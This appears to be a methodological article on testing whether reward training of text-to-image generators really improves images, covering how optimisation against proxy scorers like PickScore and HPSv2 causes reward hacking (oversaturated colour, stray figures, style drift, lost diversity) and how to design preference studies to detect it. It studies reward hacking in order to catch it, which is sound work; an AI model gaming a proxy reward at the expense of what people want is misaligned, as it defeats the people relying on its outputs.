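# Human preference studies as a test of reward gains in image generation

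## Why a higher reward score may not mean better images

In a human preference study of image generators, people look at images from different models and say which they prefer. One common use is to check whether training improved the images. Developers often train an image generator to raise an automatic score that stands in for human judgement, but the score can rise while the images get worse. To check for this, people compare images from the trained model with images from a baseline, such as the same model before that training.

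### How training raises a score

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current models start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, using the prompt to guide each step. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so a new seed gives a new picture for the same prompt. The model learns to remove noise by training on real images blended with it. In flow matching, one version of this training, the blend is x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1, where x_0 is the clean image, x_1 is pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The model predicts x_1 − x_0, the direction from image to noise. Generation starts at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards to a clean image.

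A later stage of training works on finished pictures. A program called a scorer takes a picture, usually with its prompt, and returns a number. This number is called the proxy reward because training raises it in place of the human judgement it is meant to stand for. People could in principle score the pictures themselves, but there are too many. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes training the open model FLUX.2-dev on 1,152 fresh images per step, with 150 steps in a full run.

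Two methods can train an image generator on a reward score, and both push it toward whatever scores well, including images the scorer overrates. Reinforcement learning needs only the scores. The software generates a group of images for one prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that images like the above-average ones become more likely. The other method passes gradients through the scorer. If the scorer is a neural network, the software can calculate how a small change in the image would change the score, and use that to adjust the generator's weights. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind called ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), which runs most of the noise removal as usual, tracks gradients only at the end, scores the predicted clean image, and adjusts the weights to raise the score.

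### Votes and checkers

Most proxy rewards belong to one of two families. The first consists of models such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, which are trained on records of people choosing between two images made for the same prompt. These scorers are usually fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, which *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes. The scorer gives images A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted chance that a person picks A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Fitting adjusts the scorer to match these predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The resulting score combines colour, composition, anatomy and match to the prompt in a single number.

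Liu and colleagues tested how well reward scores match human preferences, using four collections of human votes. They counted how often each scorer ranked the image that the person had chosen above the other. The average was 65% for ImageReward, 69% for PickScore and 70% for HPSv2, compared with 50% for random guessing. No scorer could reach 100%, because people also disagree with one another, but training will tend to steer the generator toward images that the scorers misjudge. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) add in *GARDO* that scorers trained on votes are accurate only on the kinds of images they were fitted to, and that training can quickly carry a generator outside that range.

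The second family consists of task checkers. A text-recognition reward reads the text in the image and compares it with the words requested in the prompt. GenEval uses an object detector to check that the right objects are present, in the right number, colour and position. These rewards are less open to dispute, since a sign either has the requested word on it or it doesn't. But they measure only what they check, so an image can have a correctly spelled shop sign and still be one that nobody would want. According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), GenEval also scores simple, unambiguous images highest, because its detector recognises them easily.

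### What reward hacking looks like

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward makes performance worse on the true objective. Here the true objective is images that serve people better, so reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises and the images get worse for people. If the proxy reward rises while the images stay about as good as before, the training has wasted computing time but doesn't meet the definition.

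Ban and colleagues trained a scorer on about five million human votes, far more than most such scorers have had, and then used it to train two generators. Another AI system, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared each result with its starting model, with 0.5 meaning parity. The best of five saved checkpoints of FLUX.2-dev scored 0.507, which is almost no improvement. The best checkpoint of Ideogram 4, which was also rewarded for correct lettering, scored 0.27, well below parity. An AI judge is only another scorer, and each result comes from a single training run. Even so, 0.27 is hard to attribute to noise, and it suggests that training a scorer on more votes does not by itself make it safe to optimise.

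The damage is often visible, and oversaturated colour is probably its best-known form. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an earlier relative of FLUX.2-dev, to raise its HPSv2 score. The score rose throughout training, but at around step 160 the images began to degrade into glaring, oversaturated colour. When they trained on a different scorer, UnifiedReward, the score also rose, but the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

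Wang and colleagues trace much of this to the arithmetic of the training method, GRPO, which rates each image by its advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, the best one gets an advantage of about 1.34, the same as if the scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Because the training method divides by the spread of the scores, a meaningless gap can have a large effect on training, and so can a slight bias in the scorer toward vivid colour. To test this, the researchers kept UnifiedReward as the scorer but replaced each image's raw score with the share of other images in its group that it outscored. The drift toward dark images shrank considerably. The scorer's bias therefore seems to determine how the images get worse, while the training method strongly affects how quickly they do.

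Trained models can also add things the prompt did not ask for or change the style. Late in one run, at step 780, Liu and colleagues found human figures in scenes whose prompts had not mentioned any. They had noticed that their scorer tended to rate images with people higher. The same run drifted toward an anime or illustrated look when the prompt left the style open. Kao and colleagues show a similar case after 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2. The prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and the trained model added a person but still got a high score. Style can also drift toward photorealism. In an example from Ban and colleagues, a model asked for a storybook illustration produced something close to a photograph. Another of their examples has garbled lettering on a napkin.

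A third form of the problem is a loss of diversity. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) describes training on PickScore without a KL penalty, the term that keeps a model close to its starting point. The outputs converged on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical images. Someone who saw only one image per prompt might not have noticed.

Rewards that check a specific task can cause their own faults. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists oversized lettering as one such fault of text-rendering rewards. Other faults appear regardless of the reward. Hong and colleagues trained four versions of Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images piece by piece rather than out of noise. One was trained on HPS, one on an object detector, one on both, and one on a scorer for how well the image matches the prompt. All four produced broken structure, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs,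 and a human body merged with a bear's head.

### Why a second scorer does not settle it

One precaution is to keep some scorers out of training and track their scores. If the proxy reward rises while a held-out score falls, something has probably gone wrong. This works in some cases. For example, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two task checkers, without a KL penalty, and tracked several scores that were not used in training.

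| Score | Before training | After 600 steps on text recognition | After 2,000 steps on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| Diversity across images | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

Each checker's own score rose sharply, while the scores from all three vote-trained scorers fell and the images became more alike. Tracking PickScore or HPSv3 would have revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues saw the same warning sign emerge more slowly, as held-out PickScore rose with the reward early in training, then stalled or declined.

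A held-out scorer is a much less dependable check when it belongs to the same family as the training score. Wang and colleagues' HPSv2-trained model produced oversaturated images, yet it beat its starting model on all three held-out quality scores. PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and an aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. Judged by those scores alone, the model had modestly improved. Prompt-following scores did fall, with GenEval dropping from 62.9 to 59.3, which gave some cause for suspicion, but none of the measurements pointed to the problem with colour.

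Reward scores can stay high when images get worse, and one likely reason is that the scorers are similar. PickScore and HPSv2 are both adapted versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and both were fitted to votes on generated images, so if one overrates an image, there is a fair chance the other will too. *Flow-GRPO* suggests that this kind of overlap is probably why its quality scores did not drop when the outputs collapsed into a single style. A scorer that looks at one image at a time also cannot detect that different seeds produce the same face. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports nearly identical faces across seeds, along with distorted bodies, in PickScore training where the scores showed no significant drop.

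Hong and colleagues tested whether different scorers miss the same faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people judged clean and one with visible structural faults, and measured how often each scorer ranked the clean image higher, counting a tie as half. HPS got 53% and ImageReward 68%. The aesthetic score got 42%, which is worse than guessing. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. If a model trained on HPS starts to produce extra limbs, a steady aesthetic score is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

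Researchers can build a scorer for a fault once they know about it. Hong and colleagues did so with about 200 example images, and their detector ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. Ban and colleagues wrote detectors for garbled lettering and photographic drift after reviewing 205 failures of their best early checkpoint. In both cases, someone had to look at the images first. A held-out scorer can catch the faults that its makers, or the people whose votes went into it, happened to cover, but new training runs keep producing faults that nobody has covered.

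### The basic trial

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking as scores going up while humans judge the images to be worse. Researchers can test for this fairly directly by asking people to judge the images.

In the simplest preference study, the experimenter gives the same prompt to the trained model and the baseline and takes one image from each. A rater sees the prompt and the two images side by side, in random order and without model names, and answers a question such as "Which image do you prefer?" The experimenter repeats this over many prompts and raters and counts how often each model wins. The proxy reward doesn't affect the vote, and raters can object to a stray figure or a lurid sky even if nobody has written a detector for it.

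Arena, a public website that ranks models by votes, runs a large-scale version of this trial. Ban and colleagues entered FLUX.2-dev there before and after training it with their full recipe, which combines a vote-trained scorer with checks on the prompt and detectors for known faults. Its rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. On the standard Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of votes if there are no ties. However, Arena matches each entrant against a pool of other models, so the 60% is inferred from how both versions did against that pool, whereas in the basic trial the same person compares the two versions' images for the same prompt.

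## Choosing the claim to test and the models to compare

A win in the basic trial means that people preferred one model's images to another's, so the claim it supports depends on which two models the experimenter compared. Developers tend to make one of four claims about reward training, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Training improved the images | Trained model against the starting model |
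| Method A hacks less than method B | Checkpoints from A and B with about the same proxy reward |
| The gain did no harm elsewhere | Trained model against the starting model, on criteria the proxy reward ignores |
| Training went too far | Several checkpoints from one run, each against the same baseline |

### Training improved the images

The starting model is the exact version from which reward training began. Developers often train in stages, so it is easy to pick too early a version. *DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple generator that went through ordinary training, then fine-tuning on 1,033 hand-picked images, then reward training with HPSv2. Its GenEval score was 74.2 after the first stage, 79.0 after the second and 82.9 after the third. Comparing the final model with the first version would wrongly attribute all 8.7 points to reward training, when 4.8 of them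 came from fine-tuning on the hand-picked images. A human preference study that compared those two versions would also mix the effects of fine-tuning and reward training.

A study needs to include the starting model even when it tests against a rival method, because the rival's model may already be damaged. *GRPO-Guard* proposes a training method of the same name that limits how much a single update can change the model. The paper compares it with two existing methods, Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev. It also combines three held-out scorers into a quality score on which the starting model gets 1.00.

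| Model | Trained on | Proxy reward, rival | Proxy reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, rival | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | Text recognition | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Text recognition | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

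GRPO-Guard beats the other trained model in every row. But both score well below 1.00 in the first row, so if these scorers are accurate, GRPO-Guard makes worse-looking images than the model it started from.

The human evaluation in *GRPO-Guard* left out the starting model. For the GenEval and text-recognition tasks, people compared 100 pairs of images, with a tie option, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard to the rival methods on image quality and overall quality. The votes are decent evidence that GRPO-Guard does less damage than its rivals, but they don't show whether any of these methods improved on the starting model. If GRPO-Guard's images and the starting model's images each beat a rival's 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split between GRPO-Guard and the starting model. The simplest remedy is to include the starting model in every study, even when the main claim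 is about two methods.

### One method hacks less than another

Two methods rarely raise the proxy reward at the same rate. If method A has raised it less, its images may look better only because training has changed them less. Matching checkpoints on proxy reward rules out this explanation. The experimenter saves checkpoints at regular intervals in both runs, scores them on prompts not used in the study, picks a reward level that both runs reached, and takes the checkpoint closest to that level from each run.

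Matching models on training steps instead can mislead, because methods learn at different speeds. One variant of Flow-GRPO that *GRPO-Guard* tested learned much faster than the original, and its held-out scores also collapsed much earlier. At an equal number of steps, it would look more harmful than the original even if it did no more damage per point of reward gained.

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is hard to compare methods that reach different text scores. Han, Liao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several methods on pairs of images ranked by text accuracy. The simplest method, which trains only on the preferred image of each pair, reached a text score of 0.74 and an HPSv3 score of 9.59. FlowDPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model reached 0.92 and 8.58. The simplest method may preserve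 the HPSv3 score better, or it may just have stopped at a lower text score. FlowDPO without the penalty scored 0.70 and 6.83, which is worse than the simplest method on both measures, so those two can be compared without matching their text scores.

The table above shows that GRPO-Guard's comparison was well matched, with scores on the two task checkers differing by at most 0.01. I would still want a comparison like this to run the rival method as its users would. Flow-GRPO normally includes a KL penalty to limit reward hacking, but these experiments ran without it. The conference version of *GRPO-Guard* adds a text-recognition comparison with the penalty on for both methods. GRPO-Guard still has the higher quality score there, but no people voted on those images.

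The other comparison would match the methods at more than one reward level. The published comparison matches them late in training, when the competing methods had already broken down, and the methods might be indistinguishable at a lower reward.

*Reward Score Matching* uses automatic scores to plot reward against diversity, or against distance from the starting model, over whole training runs. In one setting where results varied a lot between runs, the researchers averaged three. A claim about methods needs repeated runs, because comparing one checkpoint from each of two methods tests only those checkpoints. Later comparisons also depend on saved checkpoints. For GenEval, the researchers could not compare images directly with the rival method's because nobody had kept its original checkpoints.

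### The gain did no harm elsewhere

A text-recognition reward already measures spelling, so a human vote on spelling mostly confirms the reward's result. Training is more likely to harm qualities the reward doesn't measure. In example images from *GRPO-Guard*, Flow-GRPO's lettering took up more and more of the picture as training went on, until scene detail, variety and the match to the rest of the prompt collapsed. Raters in a study of that model would need to judge the scene as well as the lettering, and would need to see sets of images to judge diversity.

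Choosing a claim to test is harder for rewards trained on votes, because these rewards reflect many qualities at once. The experimenter has to base the claim on known faults, such as stray figures or a drift in style. An even vote is weak evidence that training did no harm, because a small study can easily miss a real loss. To support a claim of no harm, the study has to test that the trained model is not worse by more than a stated margin.

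### Training went too far

If a single late checkpoint loses to the starting model, training may never have helped, or it may have helped and then gone on too long. Testing a series of checkpoints can distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the win rate against the starting model should rise and then fall while the proxy reward keeps climbing. *Reward Score Matching* reports a mild version of this pattern with a held-out scorer. During GenEval training, PickScore rose at first but ended at 22.28, below the starting model's 22.67.

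Every checkpoint should be compared with the same baseline, preferably using the same baseline images. Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can hide a steady decline. Suppose the first of ten checkpoints wins 48% of votes against the starting model, and each later one wins 48% against the checkpoint before it. Each result looks close to even, but under the Bradley-Terry model the tenth checkpoint would win only about 31% of votes against the starting model.

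The spacing of the checkpoints matters too, because a series that starts after the images have begun to degrade will miss the better ones. Chen and colleagues saw that HPSv2 gave very high scores to some poor images, so they stopped training early as a precaution. Having people vote on images from a series of checkpoints would be a direct way to decide where to stop.

### Settings that can decide the vote

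Once the models are fixed, the experimenter has to make sure that the votes reflect training rather than the way each model generated its images. Guidance strength is probably the most treacherous setting. At each step of noise removal, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and guidance exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

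At w = 1 there is no exaggeration. Higher values usually improve the match to the prompt, up to a point. Han and colleagues scored two starting models at two guidance strengths, before and after FlowDPO training for text accuracy. Their HPSv3 scores were:

| Model | Guidance strength | Starting model | After FlowDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | 2.0 | 5.38 | 7.18 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 4.5 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
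| FLUX.2-klein-base-4B | 1.0 | 0.65 | 6.70 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-4B | 4.0 | 9.07 | 7.88 |

Training seems to have helped a great deal at low guidance but done harm at the higher strength. Both comparisons use equal guidance for the starting and trained models, but that is not enough, because low guidance severely weakens the starting models, while the trained ones depend much less on guidance. The main comparison should therefore use the strength at which people normally run the starting model. If the trained model works best at another strength, a second comparison can give each model its own best setting, chosen on separate prompts.

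Resolution and the number of sampling steps raise similar problems. Sharper or larger images can win votes for reasons unrelated to the reward. Some training methods also save time by generating images in fewer steps than normal, and a study that used the same reduced number of steps could favour the trained model because it was trained that way. Han and colleagues generated every image at 512 × 512 pixels with the same sampler and 40 steps.

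Many image services use a language model to expand a short prompt into a detailed one before generating an image, a step that is easy to overlook when comparing models. If only one model gets the expanded prompt, the votes partly measure the effect of the expansion. Both models should receive identical text, and raters should see the user's original prompt.

The last of these confounds is the choice of checkpoint. If five checkpoints are all exactly as good as the baseline and each gets 200 independent decisive votes, the best of the five will average a win rate of about 54% by chance. An experimenter who reports that checkpoint's win rate on the same prompts will tend to report a gain that does not exist. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and collecting the reported votes on another avoids this problem. Ban and colleagues got their near-parity result for FLUX.2-dev from the best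 of five checkpoints, so if anything it overstates the benefit of training.

### One overall question or separate criteria

Asking raters "Which image do you prefer?" lets them object to any fault, including ones nobody expected, but their votes don't show their reasons. If training improves a model's spelling but makes its images look worse, the model may tie with the original, the same result as if training had changed nothing. Raters also weigh these qualities differently, so a different group of raters can pick a different winner.

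Separate criteria can show that the trained model wins on lettering and loses on appearance, but only an overall question can show which matters more to the raters. Separate criteria can also miss a fault that fits none of them. For a test of reward hacking, it makes sense to ask one overall question and a few narrow ones.

Narrow questions need careful wording. Han and colleagues asked for two judgements on each of 30 prompts, with a tie option for each. To judge text accuracy, raters were to pick the image that "better matches the prompt, especially the requested visible text content". This wording combines text accuracy with overall match to the prompt. If one image has a correctly spelled signpost but no mountain, and the other has the mountain but a misspelled signpost, raters must decide for themselves how much the spelling counts.

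Their visual quality question asked about overall perceptual quality, including "realism, coherence, and freedom from obvious artifacts". Including realism is risky because some trained models drift toward photographs when the prompt asks for an illustration, and a rater who follows the instruction closely could reward that fault.

The three criteria in *GRPO-Guard* were image quality, text alignment and overall quality. "Text alignment" normally means the match to the prompt, but a rater looking at pictures of signs could take it to mean the lettering. "Image quality" and "overall quality" are also close enough that some raters may answer them as one question. Plainer wording would keep the qualities apart:

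- **Overall:** Which image would you rather receive for this prompt?
- **Text accuracy:** Which image has lettering closer to the words requested?
- **Match to the prompt:** Leaving the lettering aside, which image fits the description better?
- **Visual quality:** Which image is better made, given the style requested?

### What to fix before the first vote

Testing more criteria raises the chance of a false alarm. Two tasks and three criteria produce six results. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one is about 26%. Votes on related criteria tend to agree, so the true figure is usually lower, but it is still well above 5%. More criteria also leave more choice about which results to include in the summary. The text of *GRPO-Guard* claims clear superiority for its method on image quality and overall quality, while the project page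 also claims it on text alignment.

Advance registration limits this freedom. Before collecting any votes, the experimenter writes down the claim, the checkpoints and the generation settings, and posts the plan somewhere that records the date. The plan should also settle five things:

- **Main criterion.** One question decides whether the claim succeeds. The others help to explain the result.
- **Tie rule.** The plan states whether raters may choose a tie and how ties enter the win rate.
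- **Exclusions.** These cover raters who fail attention checks, and images that come out blank or that a safety filter blocks. If one model fails more often, dropping its failures will flatter it.
- **Sample size.** The plan gives the number of prompts, the number of images per prompt and the number of votes on each comparison.
- **Stopping rule.** Voting ends at the planned total, or at interim checks that the analysis allows for. An experimenter who tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first result to pass a 5% test will find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists.

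The experimenter can still explore the votes afterwards, for instance by looking separately at prompts that mention people. They should label any finding from this exploration as unplanned and, ideally, confirm it with a fresh set of votes.

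## Choosing prompts, seeds and images

A registered plan fixes how many prompts and images a study will use, but the result also depends on how the experimenter picks them. Prompts that happen to suit the trained model, or a selection of its better images, can produce a win that ordinary users would never notice. Drawing at random guards against this. For a text-recognition reward, the procedure might run as follows:

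1. Define the prompts that the claim covers, such as requests for signs, posters and labels.
2. Sort them into strata, meaning groups that training may have affected differently, such as short and long texts.
3. Draw prompts at random within each stratum.
4. Generate the same fixed number of images per prompt from each model, and keep them all.
5. Draw at random the images that raters will see.

### Which prompts

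A study needs prompts like the ones users write if it claims that training improved images for users, and prompts outside the reward's task if it claims that training did no harm elsewhere. *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on a Google image generator, describes human evaluations of five quality aspects on five prompt sets. To test whether images matched long, detailed descriptions, the researchers used 1,000 captions from DOCCI, a collection of images with such descriptions. The experimenter should also leave out any prompts used in training.

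Easy prompts can hide a real difference between models. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on the first Imagen model, compares two versions that use different text encoders, which turn the prompt into numbers. The versions got similar automatic scores on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. On DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts that test skills like counting, spatial relations and lettering, raters preferred the version with the T5-XXL encoder in all 11 categories. The prompts may not fully explain why the results differ, since only the DrawBench comparison used human votes. Still, it is plausible that ordinary captions were too easy to show the better encoder's advantage.

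Strata matter because an average can hide poor results on one kind of prompt. In another test from the same paper, raters saw an Imagen picture beside a real photograph and chose the more photorealistic one. They chose Imagen's picture about 39% of the time overall, and about 44% once the researchers removed prompts that mentioned people. Studies of reward training can base their strata on known faults. Some trained models add stray figures or drift toward one style, so it makes sense to separate prompts with and without people, and prompts that do and don't name a style.

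An experimenter can include extra prompts of a type that is of special interest, but then has to weight the results by how often users write each type. Suppose 20% of users' prompts ask for lettering, but half of the study's prompts do. If the trained model wins 75% of decisive votes on prompts that ask for lettering and 45% on the rest, the plain average is 60%. Weighted by real use, the win rate is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 45% = 51%.

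Cleaning a prompt collection can unintentionally shift these weights. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar prompts into clusters and kept one from each, cutting about 83,000 prompts to roughly 20,000. That suits training data, where near-duplicates waste computing time. In a study of ordinary use, the same step would give a rare request as much weight as a very common one.

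### Keeping every image

Picking the best image from several attempts is misleading even if the experimenter does it for both models. Suppose that, after training, 30% of a model's images have extra limbs. If the experimenter generates four images per prompt and shows the best, raters will see the fault only when all four have it, which happens about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). The Imagen researchers avoided this by using random samples with no re-ranking.

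This is harder to guarantee with someone else's images. For two of its prompt sets, *Imagen 3* evaluated the rival model DALL·E 3 using images released by that model's developers. An outsider generally can't tell how many attempts were made to produce such images.

Researchers can generate more images than the study needs, as long as they choose which ones to show at random. Showing one image from each of many prompts usually gives more precision than showing many images from a few prompts, because votes on the same prompt tend to be correlated.

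### Shared or independent seeds

For a given prompt, two models can start from the same random noise (shared seeds) or from different noise (independent seeds). Some noise leads to better pictures, so sharing seeds keeps one model from winning because it drew better noise. The same method can be used in training. Khanuja and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite image prompts, and fixed the starting noise across its attempts at each request so that differences in reward came from the wording.

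The gain depends on how closely the two models' images still follow the seed. Suppose the appeal of each model's images varies from seed to seed with standard deviation σ, and that appeal has correlation ρ between the two models' images from the same seed. Then:

variance of the difference in appeal = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, sharing seeds halves the variance compared with using independent seeds, so a study needs about half as many pairs to estimate the average difference equally well. Sharing seeds doesn't reduce the variance at ρ = 0.

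Because raters cast votes rather than measure appeal, sharing seeds changes the win rate even when the models stay the same. Suppose appeal follows a normal distribution, raters always pick the more appealing image, and the trained model leads by 0.2σ on average. The trained model then wins 56% of comparisons with independent seeds, but 62% with shared seeds if ρ = 0.8. The 56% is how often a random picture from the trained model beats a random picture from the other model, and the 62% is how often training improved a given picture. Both are reasonable to measure, but the plan should state which one the study uses, and win rates should not be compared across studies with different seed rules.

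Using the same seed for both models stops helping once training has changed the layout. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov et al., 2025) notes that composition and pose form in the early steps of noise removal and stay fairly stable afterwards. If training alters those early steps, the same seed may produce a quite different picture. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024), six seeds for the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic" gave varied poses and backgrounds in the starting model. After training on PickScore, the images from the same six seeds had lost this variety.

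In a more extreme case, Ram, Neiman and colleagues (2024) taught a generator to draw one particular backpack from a handful of photographs in *DreamBlend*. After 1,000 training steps, the model turned every starting noise into one of those photographs. They did not use reward training, but the choice of seed no longer matters in any model that has collapsed this far.

If the same seed doesn't give both models similar layouts, sharing seeds still doesn't bias the vote. The study only loses the extra precision, and the pairs behave like independent ones. Since sharing seeds does no harm, it is a sensible default when the baseline is the starting model. It makes less sense for a rival with a different architecture or resolution, which may need noise of a different shape, so the same seed would not give both models the same noise. Experimenters can use spare prompts to measure how similar the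 two models' images are with the same seed and with different seeds, and if the two figures match, sharing seeds adds no precision.

The seed should also change from prompt to prompt. If every prompt uses seed 42, the study tests the models on a single pattern of noise, and any quirk of that pattern will affect all the results.

### Pairs on which two scorers disagree

Many random pairs provide little information because both images are fine and raters have no strong preference. To look for faults, an experimenter can instead score a large pool automatically and send raters only the pairs that two scorers rank in opposite order. A rater who picks a winner in such a pair disagrees with exactly one of the scorers. For detecting reward hacking, the most useful pairs are probably those where the proxy reward scores the trained model's image higher and a held-out scorer scores the baseline's higher.

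*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of sampling to compare two scorers. One had learned directly from overall human ratings, while the other first predicted 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted. The researchers generated new images, scored them with both, and kept 194 pairs on which the scorers differed substantially. Each pair had one image that the first scorer rated highly and one that the second rated highly. Three raters judged each pair and could answer "unsure".

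The first scorer's choice got 25.6% of the votes, the second's got 24.9%, and the other 49.5% were "unsure". So about half the votes exposed no error in either scorer, even though the pairs were picked for strong disagreement. Using the scorers to find pairs saves human effort, but the two images in many pairs may still look equally good to people.

Using only pairs on which the scorers disagree is an efficient way to compare scorers, since pairs on which they agree can't show which scorer is better. It does not estimate how often one generator beats another. Suppose the scorers disagree on 5% of prompts, and the trained model wins 20% of decisive votes there and 55% elsewhere. A study of the disagreements alone would give a win rate of 20%, while the win rate over all prompts is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 55%, or about 53%.

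The experimenter can get both kinds of information by treating the pairs on which the scorers disagree as a stratum, sampling from inside and outside it, and weighting the results by each part's share of the pool. The random pairs are also needed because a search for disagreements won't find faults that neither scorer detects.

### Image groups and image sets

In the trials described so far, each model contributes one image per prompt. The images for one prompt form an image group, from which the rater picks a winner. An image set is several images that one model made for one prompt, and the rater judges it as a whole. Sets are closer to what many people see when they use image services, which typically return four to eight images per prompt, according to Khanuja and colleagues.

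Trials that show one image from each model per prompt can't reveal that a model's images lack variety. For the prompt "a dog in a park", a varied model might draw a terrier, a poodle, a collie or a greyhound with equal chance, while a repetitive model draws a collie whatever the seed. Suppose the repetitive model also draws only one of four possible versions for every other prompt, and across many prompts it produces the best-liked version no more often than the others. Both models then produce the same mix of pictures overall, so the repetitive model wins 50% of decisive votes however many prompts are used.

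The repetitive model can even win, although a user who asked it for four pictures of a dog would get four collies. Suppose it always produces the version people like best, and this version beats each of the other three 70% of the time. The varied model produces the same favourite in a quarter of trials, and each model wins half of those. The repetitive model's win rate is then 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 70% = 65%.

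Reward training pushes models in this direction, and Jena and colleagues prove why. The average reward for a prompt is the sum of each possible image's score multiplied by the chance of producing that image. This average can't exceed the highest score, and it reaches that score only if the model produces nothing but top-scoring images. If three possible images score 8, 9 and 10, producing them equally often earns an average of 9, while always producing the last one earns 10. The researchers call this the inevitability of reward hacking. Their proof assumes a model that can produce any mix of images and has no KL penalty or similar restraint, so real models don't usually end up producing a single image. The proof doesn't show whether the lost variety leaves people worse off, but raters can help to answer that if they see sets of images.

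A model can also start producing similar images for different prompts. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, styles, layouts and photographic tones. After FLUX.1-dev was trained with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, its score for style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.044 and its score for tonal variety from 0.408 to 0.168. The trained model also produced nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different ones. An image set would not show this because it comes from a single prompt, so raters would need to see a sheet of images from several prompts at once.

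### Who first asked people to judge sets

The original Imagen study, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, is a reasonable early template for this kind of trial. In its DrawBench evaluation, raters saw two sets of eight images, one from each model, and could prefer either model or say they were indifferent. They judged image quality and match to the prompt, but not diversity.

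A month earlier, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL·E 2 paper, had also used sets of images. Raters saw two grids of 16 images and chose the more diverse one or answered "Not sure". The study used 1,000 COCO captions. It is the closer precedent for a test of reward hacking because raters judged diversity directly, which single-image trials miss.

### Three set designs

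Three later studies have developed the format in different ways. Those by Jena and colleagues and by Sorokin and colleagues deal with reward training. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) compares general-purpose generators but examines diversity much more carefully.

| | Jena and colleagues | Albuquerque and colleagues | Sorokin and colleagues |
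|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40, chosen by hand | 86, each with a named attribute | From a test set of 400 captions |
| Images per side | 9, drawn from 50 | 8, drawn from 20 | One row |
| Raters | 36 | 20, with 5 per comparison | 20, with 3 per task |
| Votes | Over 1,500 | 24,591, including pilots | 4,800 |
| Judged | Diversity, quality, match to the prompt | Diversity in the named attribute | Diversity, appeal, match to the prompt |
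| Answers besides a winner | Equal | Equally diverse; unable to answer | No preference |

Jena and colleagues compared two ways of using a reward-trained model. In DRaFT, which passes gradients through the scorer, the trained model generates the whole image. In their method, AIG, the starting model dominates the early steps and the trained model gradually takes over. They tested both methods on two generators, each trained on PickScore and on HPSv2. For every prompt, they generated 50 images with each method, using the same starting noise for both. A web page picked a prompt and a configuration at random, drew nine of the 50 image numbers, shuffled the order and showed the results side by side.

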